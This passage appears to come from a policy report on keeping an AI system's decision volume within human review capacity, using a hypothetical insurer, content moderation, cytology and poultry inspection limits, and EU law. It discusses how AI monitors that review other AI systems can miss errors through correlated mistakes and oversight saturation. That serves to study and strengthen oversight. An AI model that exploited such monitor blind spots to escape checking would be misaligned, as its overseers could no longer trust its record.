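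In the simulation, radiologists cleared the whole list every day. If claims arrive faster than the insurer's reviewers can check them, ageing will not ensure that low-priority claims are reviewed on time. Eventually every claim will pass the maximum wait, and the queue will return to order of arrival. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance what happens to claims that reach their deadline unreviewed, as in the last column of the table.

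### A simulation of triage with too few audits

In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (August 2026), Arslan tested what happens when a queue holds more decisions than its auditors can review. In the simulation, AI agents allocated scarce hospital beds to disaster victims, and separate AI agents audited the decisions. The patients came in pairs who had the same medical needs but differed in one personal attribute, such as nationality or religion. Arslan counted a result as biased if the two patients in a pair got different outcomes.

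When the auditors had unlimited capacity, they reviewed every biased decision and caught 81.6% of them. When they could review only one case per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions and caught 85.7% of those, which is not significantly different from the earlier 81.6%. The share of biased decisions that nobody noticed rose from 18.4% to 43.8%, almost entirely because the auditors reviewed fewer of them.

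Arslan then kept the auditors' capacity the same but showed them first the decisions that denied treatment or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. They now reviewed 91.7% of the biased decisions, and the share that nobody noticed fell to 20.8%. The rule needed no estimate of probability or severity, so even a crude ordering may be much better than order of arrival.

These percentages are based on small numbers, 21 of 32 biased decisions reviewed in order of arrival and 22 of 24 with the new order. The improvement in coverage is statistically significant, but the fall in unnoticed bias is not.

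The finding that judgment did not get worse under load also does not carry over to people. The auditors were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, which does not get tired or hurry when the queue is long. The limit reduced the number of cases they saw without reducing the time they had for each. An organisation can do something similar with human reviewers only if it does not cut the time for each case when the queue grows, and instead lets the remaining cases wait or go unreviewed.

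### Random checks and the overall error rate

Suppose an update makes the insurer's AI system confidently pay for a type of damage that the policy excludes. The claims get low scores, so no reviewer sees them, and customers who receive money they are not owed are unlikely to complain. If the fault affects 1,000 of the 970,000 unreviewed claims, a random check of 3,000 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. If reviewers notice 75% of such errors, the chance of finding the fault is about 90%. The insurer can then search for similar payments and raise their scores.

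Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. If the insurer chose those claims at random and hid the AI system's answer, it could compare the human and AI decisions without automation bias affecting the result.

The random check is also the only part of the insurer's plan that can show how accurate the AI system is on claims outside the queue. Suppose reviewers find 1,800 errors among the 30,000 claims they check before action. That is an error rate of 6%, but the insurer chose those claims because they were risky. If the random check finds 15 errors in 3,000 claims, or 0.5%, the estimate for the other 970,000 claims is 4,850 errors. The estimated total is then 6,650 errors in a million claims, or about 0.67%, which is roughly a ninth of the rate in the queue.

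The error rate in the queue can also change when the AI system has not. If the insurer hired more reviewers, they would work further down the list and check lower-risk claims, so they would find errors in a smaller share of the claims they checked. A manager might conclude that the system had improved. If the insurer improved its priority score instead, reviewers would find errors in a larger share of claims, and the system would seem to have got worse.

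Inverse-probability weighting cannot correct this without a random check, because no weight can stand in for claims that had no chance of selection.

### How platforms rank posts

Social networks use similar factors to decide which posts moderators see first. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a move away from reviewing reported posts in chronological order. Moderators had spent most of their time on users' reports, many of them about minor or harmless posts. Under the new system, the company's software may remove posts it rates as almost certain to break the rules, and it ranks less certain cases for people to review. According to the company, the main factors in the ranking are how much harm a post could do, how quickly it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

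TikTok made a similar change. In *Evolving our approach to content enforcement*, Keenan (2023) writes that the company used to review as widely as it could and remove as much as possible. It then began giving more weight to the severity of a possible violation and to a video's expected reach, based on the account's following. TikTok may also send a video to moderators once it has many views, which can catch videos that become popular unexpectedly.

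The number of people who will see a post multiplies the harm it can do. A post with a 50% chance of breaking the rules that 100 people will see has an expected 50 harmful views. A post with a 5% chance that 100,000 people will see has 5,000. If the harm per view is the same, reviewers should see the second post first, even though it probably breaks no rules.

A ranking by reach could neglect small languages, because even the most popular post in Slovak reaches far fewer people than a popular one in English. A platform can avoid this by ranking each language separately and giving each its own moderators. Neither company's account includes the weights it gives to the factors, so outsiders cannot tell how harmful or popular a post must be before a person reviews it.

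In a draft consolidated code from June 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, have a policy for ranking the posts they review. The ranking should reflect how many UK users might see a post, how severe the harm could be and how likely the post is to be illegal. Ofcom also recommends that these services set targets for both speed and accuracy, so that moderators do not meet one by neglecting the other.

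For images that software has matched to known child abuse material, the draft code reverses part of this order, and moderators should give priority to the images most likely to be false matches. The two rules are consistent because both put the decisions most likely to be wrong first. When a post is still up, the error would be leaving illegal content online, so moderators start with the most suspicious posts. They start with the least suspicious images when software has already taken the images down, because the error would then be a wrongful removal.

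Meta applies the second approach in cross-check, a system that gives some posts an extra review before the company enforces its rules against them. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, says Meta ranks posts by topic sensitivity, severity of the penalty, probability of a false positive, predicted reach and account sensitivity. Account sensitivity depends largely on lists that Meta has compiled, so Meta may give a listed user's post an extra review but not an unknown user's post, even if removing either would be equally doubtful.

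A platform can't use any of these queues to measure how much harmful content it has missed. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful posts mainly because nobody detected or reported them. It therefore also measures prevalence, which Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) describes as the likelihood that someone sees violating content the company missed. To estimate prevalence, a platform has to examine posts that people viewed, whether or not its software flagged them.

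## Using AI to review AI decisions

A second AI system can check every decision the first one makes, including those that human reviewers would never get to. As volume grows, it needs more computing power but not more staff. Meta is already moving most of its content review to AI. Some people think automated review makes volume caps unnecessary.

Automated review is very cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI models make about 5,000 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met a single criterion. Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation, took 29 seconds and cost about six cents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model, cost about $20, or 325 times as much. At Gemini's price, a million judgments would cost about $4,100, whereas the hypothetical insurer would pay people $6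 million to check a million claims. Checking a claim may involve longer documents and several criteria, but even at ten times Gemini's price, automated review would cost less than 1% as much as human review.

### Flagged claims and passed claims

The usual arrangement, which resembles Recidiviz's, has four steps:

1. The first AI system decides a claim.
2. The automated reviewer reads the claim and the decision, then flags the decision as doubtful or passes it.
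3. People check every flagged decision and correct the errors they find.
4. People also check a random sample of the decisions that the automated reviewer passed.

Suppose the insurer's AI system gets 1,000 of a million claims wrong. The automated reviewer flags 90% of those errors and 1% of the correct decisions.

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
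| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

People need 1,089 hours to review the flagged claims at six minutes each. About one in 12 of these claims is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 overall, so the prevalence effect should be weaker than in ordinary review. If people still caught only 75% of the flagged errors, they would miss 225, in addition to the 100 errors that were never flagged.

The insurer does not know that the passed claims contain 100 errors. If people checked only the flagged claims, they could find at most 900 errors, whether the automated reviewer missed 100 others or 10,000. Suppose people catch every error they see, and find none in a random sample of 3,000 passed claims. The insurer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,000 errors remain. But if the automated reviewer caught 900 errors and missed almost 1,000, its detection rate would be only 48%. To show with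 the same confidence that the detection rate is at least 80%, people would need to check about 13,200 passed claims without finding an error.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows this difficulty in practice. An AI scanner looked for flaws in records of AI agents taking tests. People then checked both flagged and unflagged records, aiming for 25 of each from every test. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, so the estimates of the scanner's detection rate had wide confidence intervals.

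The sample also has to include claims that the automated reviewer passed with high confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a testing method that uses an imperfect AI labeller. The method's statistical guarantee holds only if every true failure has some chance of being checked by a person.

### How often AI reviewers agree with people

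Developers usually test an automated reviewer by comparing its labels with people's. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which examines undesirable behaviour in AI models, the automated reviewer agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol matched human labels on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 studies that measured agreement with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

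On some tasks, the AI agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. These results are a good argument for automated review, especially if the alternative is a tired person approving a claim every 17 seconds.

But when errors are rare, a reviewer can have a high agreement rate and still miss all of them. In one test in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an automated reviewer passed all 105 responses. It agreed with the researchers on 102, and the other three were the only inaccuracies the researchers had found. Similarly, a reviewer that passed all of the insurer's claims would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the useful reviewer in the table.

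Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then:

κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the reviewer that passed everything, the observed agreement (*a*) and the agreement expected by chance (*e*) are both 102/105, so kappa is zero. One healthcare study in Li and colleagues' review found 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59. For the insurer, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful than percentage agreement or kappa, because they show how many errors remain and how much work the flags create.

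Agreement also depends on the cases and on which experts provide the labels. Li and colleagues describe an automated reviewer that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority on only 51%. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. The insurer therefore has to test its automated reviewer on its own claims.

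### When models make the same mistakes

Suppose the insurer adds a second automated reviewer and sends people any claim that either one flags. If each misses 10% of errors, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both miss only 1%, or 10 of the 1,000 errors. But this is correct only if their mistakes are independent. If each has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share of errors that both miss is:

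*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by asking models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. With a correlation of 0.56, the insurer's two reviewers would both miss about 60 of the 1,000 errors, six times as many as the multiplication gives. The second reviewer could also add up to 9,990 false alarms, which would take people almost 1,000 hours to check.

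Adding AI reviewers provides little extra evidence when their errors are correlated. The three models provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. Ten reviewers built from smaller open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, provided about as much as 3.5 independent ones.

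Buying the second reviewer from a different company may not help. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and adding them to the vote made it less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone.

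*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

An AI reviewer with a different design may still repeat the errors of the AI it checks. Rao and Callison-Burch expected Jev, which does not reason in words before answering, to make different mistakes from ordinary language models. But on Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Because the models shared these errors, sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most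 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, though it did save money.

Some of these shared errors may be disagreements with faulty or unusually lenient human labels. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that gets the question right appears to make the same mistake. Part of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models also arises because some questions are hard for all of them. The exact correlations therefore may not apply to insurance claims, but the insurer should measure whether the models' errors are independent rather than assume it.

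The most important correlation is between the automated reviewer's errors and those of the system it checks. Suppose the reviewer decides each claim from scratch and flags any disagreement. If it repeated 64% of the claims system's errors, as the leading models repeated each other's, it would catch only 360 of the 1,000 errors. A detection rate of 90%, measured on mistakes made by staff or by an older system, would greatly overstate the share it catches.

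Some errors escape many models because the rules are unclear. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examines 110 pieces of defective work that AI models checked against written specifications. Twenty readings by models from three families left 57 of the defects unflagged, and forty readings by models from six families still left 32. Two raters agreed that the specification did not settle the right answer for 44 of the 57. The insurer would have the same problem if its policy did not say whether "storm damage" includes flooding from a blocked drain. More automated reviewers cannot settle that question, so a person has to decide what the policy means.

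### Combining AI labels with human ones

An automated reviewer can also help the insurer estimate its error rate. But when errors are rare, the share of claims it flags is a poor estimate because, as with human reviewers, it includes false alarms. In the first example, the reviewer flagged 1.09% of claims when only 0.1% were wrong.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the AI's labels with a smaller number of human ones. In the basic method, described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the AI labels every case and people label a random sample. The difference between the two sets of labels in the sample shows how far the AI's overall figure is likely to be off:

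estimate = AI rate for all cases − (AI rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the insurer's system gets 1% of a million claims wrong. The automated reviewer, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, flags 1.89% of all claims. People check 10,000 random claims and catch every error. By chance, the sample contains 110 errors instead of the expected 100, so the human labels alone would put the error rate at 1.10%. The automated reviewer flags 198 of the sampled claims, or 1.98%, which is 0.88 percentage points higher than the rate people found. Subtracting that difference from the overall flag rate of 1.89% gives 1.01%, much closer to the true rate. The correction works because the automated reviewer flagged a larger share of the sample than of all claims, a sign that the sample contained more errors than usual.

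*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid even if the AI's labels are poor, provided that the AI produces them independently of the audit data. Poor labels just don't reduce the human work. If the insurer adjusted its automated reviewer to do well on the sampled claims, the insurer would need a new sample. The human labels also have to be right, because the method would count any error that people missed as a correct decision.

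False alarms can make the basic method worse than ignoring the AI. With the insurer's automated reviewer and a 1% error rate, the method would need about 9% more human checks than an ordinary random sample to reach the same precision. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the AI's labels according to how well they predict the human labels, which makes the result essentially never worse than using human labels alone.

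Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the share of human checks saved is roughly the squared correlation between the AI's labels and the right ones. If *p* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of cases the AI flags, then:

saving ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*))

The table uses this formula to compare four automated reviewers.

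| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Saving if 10% of decisions are wrong | Saving if 1% are wrong | Saving if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 37% | 8% | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 80% | 42% | 7% |
| 99% | 1% | 90% | 49% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 88% | 81% | 43% |

The saving shrinks when errors are rare because most flags are then false alarms. At an error rate of 0.1%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% barely helps, but reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the saving from 7% to 43%.

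*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an automated reviewer is right no more often than the system it checks, no unbiased method based on a uniform random sample can save more than half of the human labels. To save more than half when checking a claims system that is right 99.9% of the time, the reviewer would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. This is possible when checking is much easier than deciding, for example if the reviewer only has to compare a payment with the policy limit.

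The insurer can do much better if it uses the flags to choose which claims people check. In the first example, people check all 10,890 flagged claims anyway to correct the errors. If they catch all 900 errors in those claims, the only uncertainty is how many errors are among the passed claims (100 in this example). Estimating the total number of errors to a given precision then takes about a tenth as many random checks as it would without the automated reviewer.

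### Whether the insurer still needs a cap

Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE that AI should oversee AI. He wants the monitoring system to be independent of the one it monitors, and every action to be logged and reversible. Under those conditions, his case is strong for an organisation with a limit on its error rate. People must sample almost the same number of passed claims whatever the volume, and the automated reviewer can check as many decisions as the insurer can pay for.

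The number of flagged claims still grows with volume. After 300 hours of random checks, the insurer's staff have 4,500 hours left, enough for 45,000 flagged claims. At the flag rate in the first example, the system could settle about 4.1 million claims a month before staff fell behind, 86 times the full-review cap of 48,000. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise the limit to almost 24 million. If the insurer never expects that many claims, a cap based on reviewer hours would make no practical difference.

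Naito replies that somebody must verify the verifier. A third AI system could check the second, but the insurer would then need to know how often the third was wrong. At some point it needs people, or another trusted source, to establish the right answers. Human checking then shifts from judging claims to measuring the automated reviewer. Inagaki says the measurement has to continue after launch because the underlying models can change unpredictably. If the insurer updates its claims system and its automated reviewer at different times, it has to remeasure the reviewer's error detection after each update.

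This work may be modest under a rate limit. But under a count limit of 100 missed errors a month, the insurer would have to stop at a million claims even if its reviewers had time to spare. To show that fewer than 100 errors remained, it would also need to check about 29,000 random passed claims without finding an error. That is almost as many as it would need to check without the automated reviewer, even though automated review reduces the number of errors.

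Li and colleagues suggest that AI handle routine checks and send uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. The insurer could use the automated reviewer as a second check on the proposed refusals that people already review, and a senior colleague could look again whenever the human and automated reviewers disagreed.

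## Existing limits on work per inspector or reviewer

Limits on a reviewer's daily caseload are much older than modern AI. US laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have worked under a federal limit for more than 30 years, and it has had to be adapted for computers that do part of the reading.

### Cervical cancer screening

A cytotechnologist examines cells from a Pap test under a microscope and decides whether any look abnormal. Under the federal rule, which appears in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and 100 slides must take at least eight hours. People who spend less time at the microscope have a lower limit:

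maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100/8

The rule therefore limits reading speed to an average of one slide every 4.8 minutes. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist and laboratory inspector Robert Bredt points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by reading that slide in under four minutes.

The figure of 100 is a maximum, and laboratories must not treat it as a performance target. A supervisor must set an individual limit for each technologist based on the accuracy of their past readings, and reassess it every six months.

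A supervisor confirms every Pap slide that the technologist finds abnormal. For negative results, a second qualified person rescreens at least 10% of cases before the laboratory reports them, including some from patients at higher risk. Most negative slides are therefore read only once, which is why the first reader's pace matters so much. Suppose a technologist reads 2,000 slides a month, calls 1,900 negative and is wrong about 19 of those. A random 10% rescreen would include only about two of the 19. Over six months it would include about 11 errors, enough to identify a technologist who is much less accurate than colleagues, but more than 100 patients would still have received a wrong result.

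The 100-slide limit followed a scandal in November 1987, when the Wall Street Journal reported that cut-price laboratories gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee when Paxton interviewed her. Congress passed new laboratory legislation in 1988, and the limit became a central part of it.

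Moriarty says regulators chose the limit "without any scientific backing". Studies available by 2010 did find that technologists missed more abnormal slides as their volume rose. In her view, a regulator should first decide what share of abnormal slides technologists ought to find. If that share were 95%, and technologists could reach it only by reading 40 or fewer slides a day, the limit should be 40.

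She believes that workload limits helped improve screening after 1988 and did more than proficiency tests, which use unusually clear slides. But laboratories also began to review past slides and monitor each technologist's results, and later adopted better sample preparation and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The limits' own contribution is therefore unknown. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comment to a federal advisory committee, Gill (2012) argues that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone is not enough.

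| Limit | Slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, without a device | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| New York, Pap tests | 80 | 6.0 minutes |
| New York, with the director's approval | 96 | 5.0 minutes |
| First computer-assisted device (2003) | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| Second computer-assisted device | 170 | 2.8 minutes |

The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the state's limit for Pap tests to the federal limit of 100 and dropping the director's exception. The state would still require laboratories to assess technologists every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a computer-assisted device.

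These devices find the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and the technologist looks at those first. If they look normal, the technologist can call the slide negative. Otherwise, the technologist has to examine the whole slide. Laboratories and inspectors disagreed for years about how to count slides that needed both steps. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration decided that a partial review counts as half a slide, and a partial review followed by a full one counts as one and a half.

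If a share *x* of slides needs the full review, each slide counts as 0.5 + *x* on average, so the daily maximum is:

slides per day = 100/(0.5 + *x*)

A technologist could read 200 slides if none needed a full review, 143 if a fifth did, and 100 if half did, which is no more than without the device. The limit thus accounts for the time each slide needs as well as the number of slides.

The permitted doubling was still generous, because most studies found the devices raised productivity by only 30% to 50%. Michael Henry, then director of cytology at the Mayo Clinic, told Paxton that nobody yet knew how the new limits affected accuracy.

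Laboratories adapted to the rule in ways its writers had tried to prevent. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of technologists had their personal limit set at the maximum. Moriarty had heard rumours of employers telling technologists to finish 200 slides before they went home. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach. Laboratories checked that nobody had read more than 100 slides, but overlooked people who had read fewer slides in too few hours. When an inspector finds a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the technologist read that day.

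### Poultry inspection

US law requires a government inspector to examine the carcass of every slaughtered bird, so the speed of the line determines how much time the inspector has for each one. Under the older systems, inspectors along the line look for diseased or damaged birds and tell plant employees what to trim or discard. One of these systems allows 35 birds a minute and another allows 91.

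In *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) introduced a faster option for inspecting poultry. In plants that choose it, employees sort, wash and trim the birds, and a government inspector at the end of the line examines those that remain. The standard limit for chickens is 140 birds a minute, or 0.43 seconds a bird. FSIS let 20 plants from an earlier pilot run at up to 175 a minute, and from 2018 it considered waivers for others that met certain criteria.

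FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposes to let all chicken plants in this system run at 175 birds a minute, which leaves the inspector 0.34 seconds per bird. It would define the maximum line speed as the speed at which an inspector can effectively inspect each carcass. In principle, this is a volume cap based on review capacity. The inspector in charge could also slow the line if inspection became ineffective or the plant lost control of contamination. A separate FSIS proposal for pigs would set no numerical limit for plants that keep contamination under control, and would rely on the inspector's power to slow the line.

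FSIS argues that inspectors can work faster because the birds they see have already been sorted and are more likely to pass. But sorting could also make inspection less reliable because of the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss problems more often when problems are rare.

The evidence on contamination comes mainly from a study that FSIS commissioned using data from 2018 and 2019. It found no significant increase in salmonella or in recorded breaches of food safety rules at plants with waivers. However, those plants had to qualify for their waivers, so they may have been better run than the rest. The breach records are also ambiguous, because a rushed inspector may notice and record fewer problems. Salmonella tests do not depend on an inspector's eyesight, but they cannot show whether inspectors missed visibly diseased birds. FSIS could measure that by having a second inspector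 examine a random sample of birds that had passed, without time pressure.

FSIS cites a study it completed in January 2025, in which researchers visited plants, interviewed workers and measured physical strain. The study found that faster evisceration lines, where machines remove the birds' organs, were not associated with a higher risk of muscle and joint disorders. This is plausible if machines do the extra work. In *NCC Praises USDA Announcement Updating Outdated Chicken Processing Regulations*, the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade body, describes this part of the line as almost entirely automated. Workers who hang or cut birds by hand might still have to work faster unless the plant hired more of them, so the number of birds each worker handles is more informative about injury risk than line speed.

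The Council also says that the industry's injury and illness rate fell by 90% over 30 years as lines became faster. Many other things changed in that time, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of speed. Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) opposes the faster limits for both chickens and turkeys. FSIS estimates the net benefit at about $184 million a year in its middle scenario.

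### Fees and limits on arriving work

Some patent offices charge applicants extra for long applications. A patent claim is a numbered statement of what the applicant wants to protect, and each one takes time to examine. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges extra for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth. The US office charges extra for claims beyond 20 and for applications longer than 100 sheets, and Japan's examination fee rises with each claim.

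Applicants responded by changing how they wrote their applications. After the European office introduced higher fees for excess claims in 2008, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection did not. Descriptions have grown longer for two decades where an office charges for claims but effectively not for length. Patent advisers recommend putting several versions of an invention into one claim to avoid the fee. Examiners may therefore have fewer claims to read but not much less work.

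A fee also does not limit anyone who expects each application to earn more than it costs. A fee high enough to stop a wealthy company would exclude many smaller applicants.

The US office tried a firmer limit in 2007, adopting a rule that would have entitled applicants to at most 25 claims, of which five could be independent (standing alone instead of adding detail to another claim). Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. The episode is better evidence of the legal obstacles to such limits than of how applicants would have rewritten their applications.

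Naito's proposed remedy for shifting work from one feature to another is a score that counts several features at once:

*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

Each *x* is a count, such as the number of claims or pages, divided by the median in a fixed set of past applications. Each *w* is a weight, which an office would estimate from records of how long examiners took. Suppose all the weights are 1. An application with twice the median number of claims and the median number of pages scores 2, and it still scores 2 if the applicant halves the claims and doubles the pages. The floor of 1 prevents an applicant from offsetting a large number of claims with an unusually short description.

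Nobody has yet tested a combined score of this kind against actual review times, and applicants could eventually learn to evade it too.

arXiv, the preprint server whose limit of two new submissions per author each month came up earlier, announced that policy on October 1, 2026. It also limits each author to three active submissions. Two months is too short to judge how researchers will adapt, but some responses are easy to predict. Five co-authors who take turns could submit ten papers a month, and an author could combine two short papers into a long one. The limit also does not cap the total, which can still grow with the number of authors.

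Other limits apply to types of work instead of people. In 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, which moved some of the checking to journals and conferences. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere. If they did, some of the moderation work moved to other servers.

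### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The high-risk category includes systems that price life and health insurance. If the hypothetical insurer's system only settles property claims, it would probably fall outside this category.

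These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Article 14 sets no general maximum caseload and no minimum number of reviewers. Naito observes that oversight mandates like this one specify what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity should keep pace with the volume of decisions.

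The Act sets one numerical rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. If each check takes five minutes, each identification takes ten minutes of reviewer time, so an organisation with 100 reviewer hours a week could act on at most 600 identifications. The rule is in effect a full-review cap, although it is not written as a limit on volume.

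Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, like the British rule that Duncan Smith's taskforce wanted to abolish. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

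An insurer could comply in two ways, which create very different amounts of work. If it claimed that people make its decisions, those people would have to actually decide. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, though its guidance is not presented as an interpretation of the law. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who had the final say over suspects but often followed an algorithm's risk score. On this view, an insurer that relied on people to make a million significant decisions, at six minutes each, would need 833 reviewers, which it does not have.

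If the insurer instead relied on the contract exception, its review load would depend on how many customers asked for a person to review their case. If 5% of the 10,000 customers it refused each month asked, and each request took 40 minutes, the insurer would need about 333 reviewer hours a month. The load would fall if customers did not know they could ask, even if just as many refusals were wrong.

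The Digital Services Act also requires human involvement when a user contests a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, and the platform cannot rely on automated means alone. The Act requires very large platforms to disclose how many moderators they have and in which languages they work, but it sets no minimum number of moderators and no maximum caseload.

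### Applying the older rules to AI

The cytology rule limits how many slides one person may read. It restrains a laboratory's total only because a person has to examine every slide, and poultry law creates the same link by requiring an inspection of every carcass. Most AI decisions have no equivalent requirement, so a limit per reviewer would cap their volume only if another rule specified which decisions people must review. If a regulator limited the insurer's reviewers to 80 claims in eight hours, reviewers would have six minutes for each claim they reviewed, but the AI system could still settle a million claims a month.

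The insurer could easily count cases by the work they need, too. If an ordinary claim takes six minutes and a proposed refusal takes 12, the refusal should count as two claims. The insurer could also enforce the limit better than a laboratory with paper forms, because its software records when a reviewer opens and closes each claim. The software could flag a reviewer who finished 30 claims in an hour, even if their daily total looked normal.

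Laboratories' accuracy checks are harder to copy. Laboratories compare abnormal Pap results with later tissue samples, and when a patient has a serious abnormality, they re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. A wrongly refused insurance claim may never produce such evidence, so the insurer would have to create its own by planting known errors or having two people independently decide a sample of claims.

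Six months between assessments could also be too long for people who review a frequently updated AI system. New York's closer supervision of technologists who start using a new device is a better model.

FSIS granted waivers for faster poultry lines only to plants that met its criteria, so its study could not fully separate the effect of speed from the quality of the plants. If the insurer tests a higher limit, it can avoid this problem by assigning workloads at random, as in its test of normal and slower days.

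The patent fees show why it matters what a cap counts. If the insurer capped the number of decisions its AI system could make, a manager could meet the cap by combining ten claims from one business customer into a single decision. A cap based on reviewer hours would be harder to evade this way, because checking the combined claim properly would take longer.

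## Setting a volume cap and acting when it is reached

Three published designs limit the work entering a system to what people have time to review. The Gradient Institute's design limits the load on each reviewer, Naito's design limits an institution's total review time, and Recidiviz's design raises volume in phases. The hypothetical insurer can borrow from all three but must work out its own numbers.

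### Thresholds for each reviewer

Australia's AI Safety Institute published the Gradient Institute's framework in August 2026. In it, Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than people can check them and each added agent makes the problem worse. They warn that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

An organisation that set the recommended maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period would track the six signals in this table. The other two columns suggest how overload would usually affect each signal and what else could have the same effect.

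| Signal | Effect of overload | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time that cases wait for approval | Rises | Reviewers are absent |
| Approvals per hour | Rise | Cases are simpler |
| Time spent on each case | Falls | Reviewers have better tools |
| Share of cases referred to someone senior | Falls | The rules are clearer |
| Share of AI decisions overturned | Falls | The AI system has improved |
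| Share of seeded errors caught | Falls | The seeded errors are harder |

The insurer should look at the signals together, because reviewers can keep the queue short by rushing, and a manager who watched only waiting times would not notice. If waiting times are steady but reviewers spend less time on each claim and catch fewer seeded errors, they are probably handling the extra work by checking less carefully.

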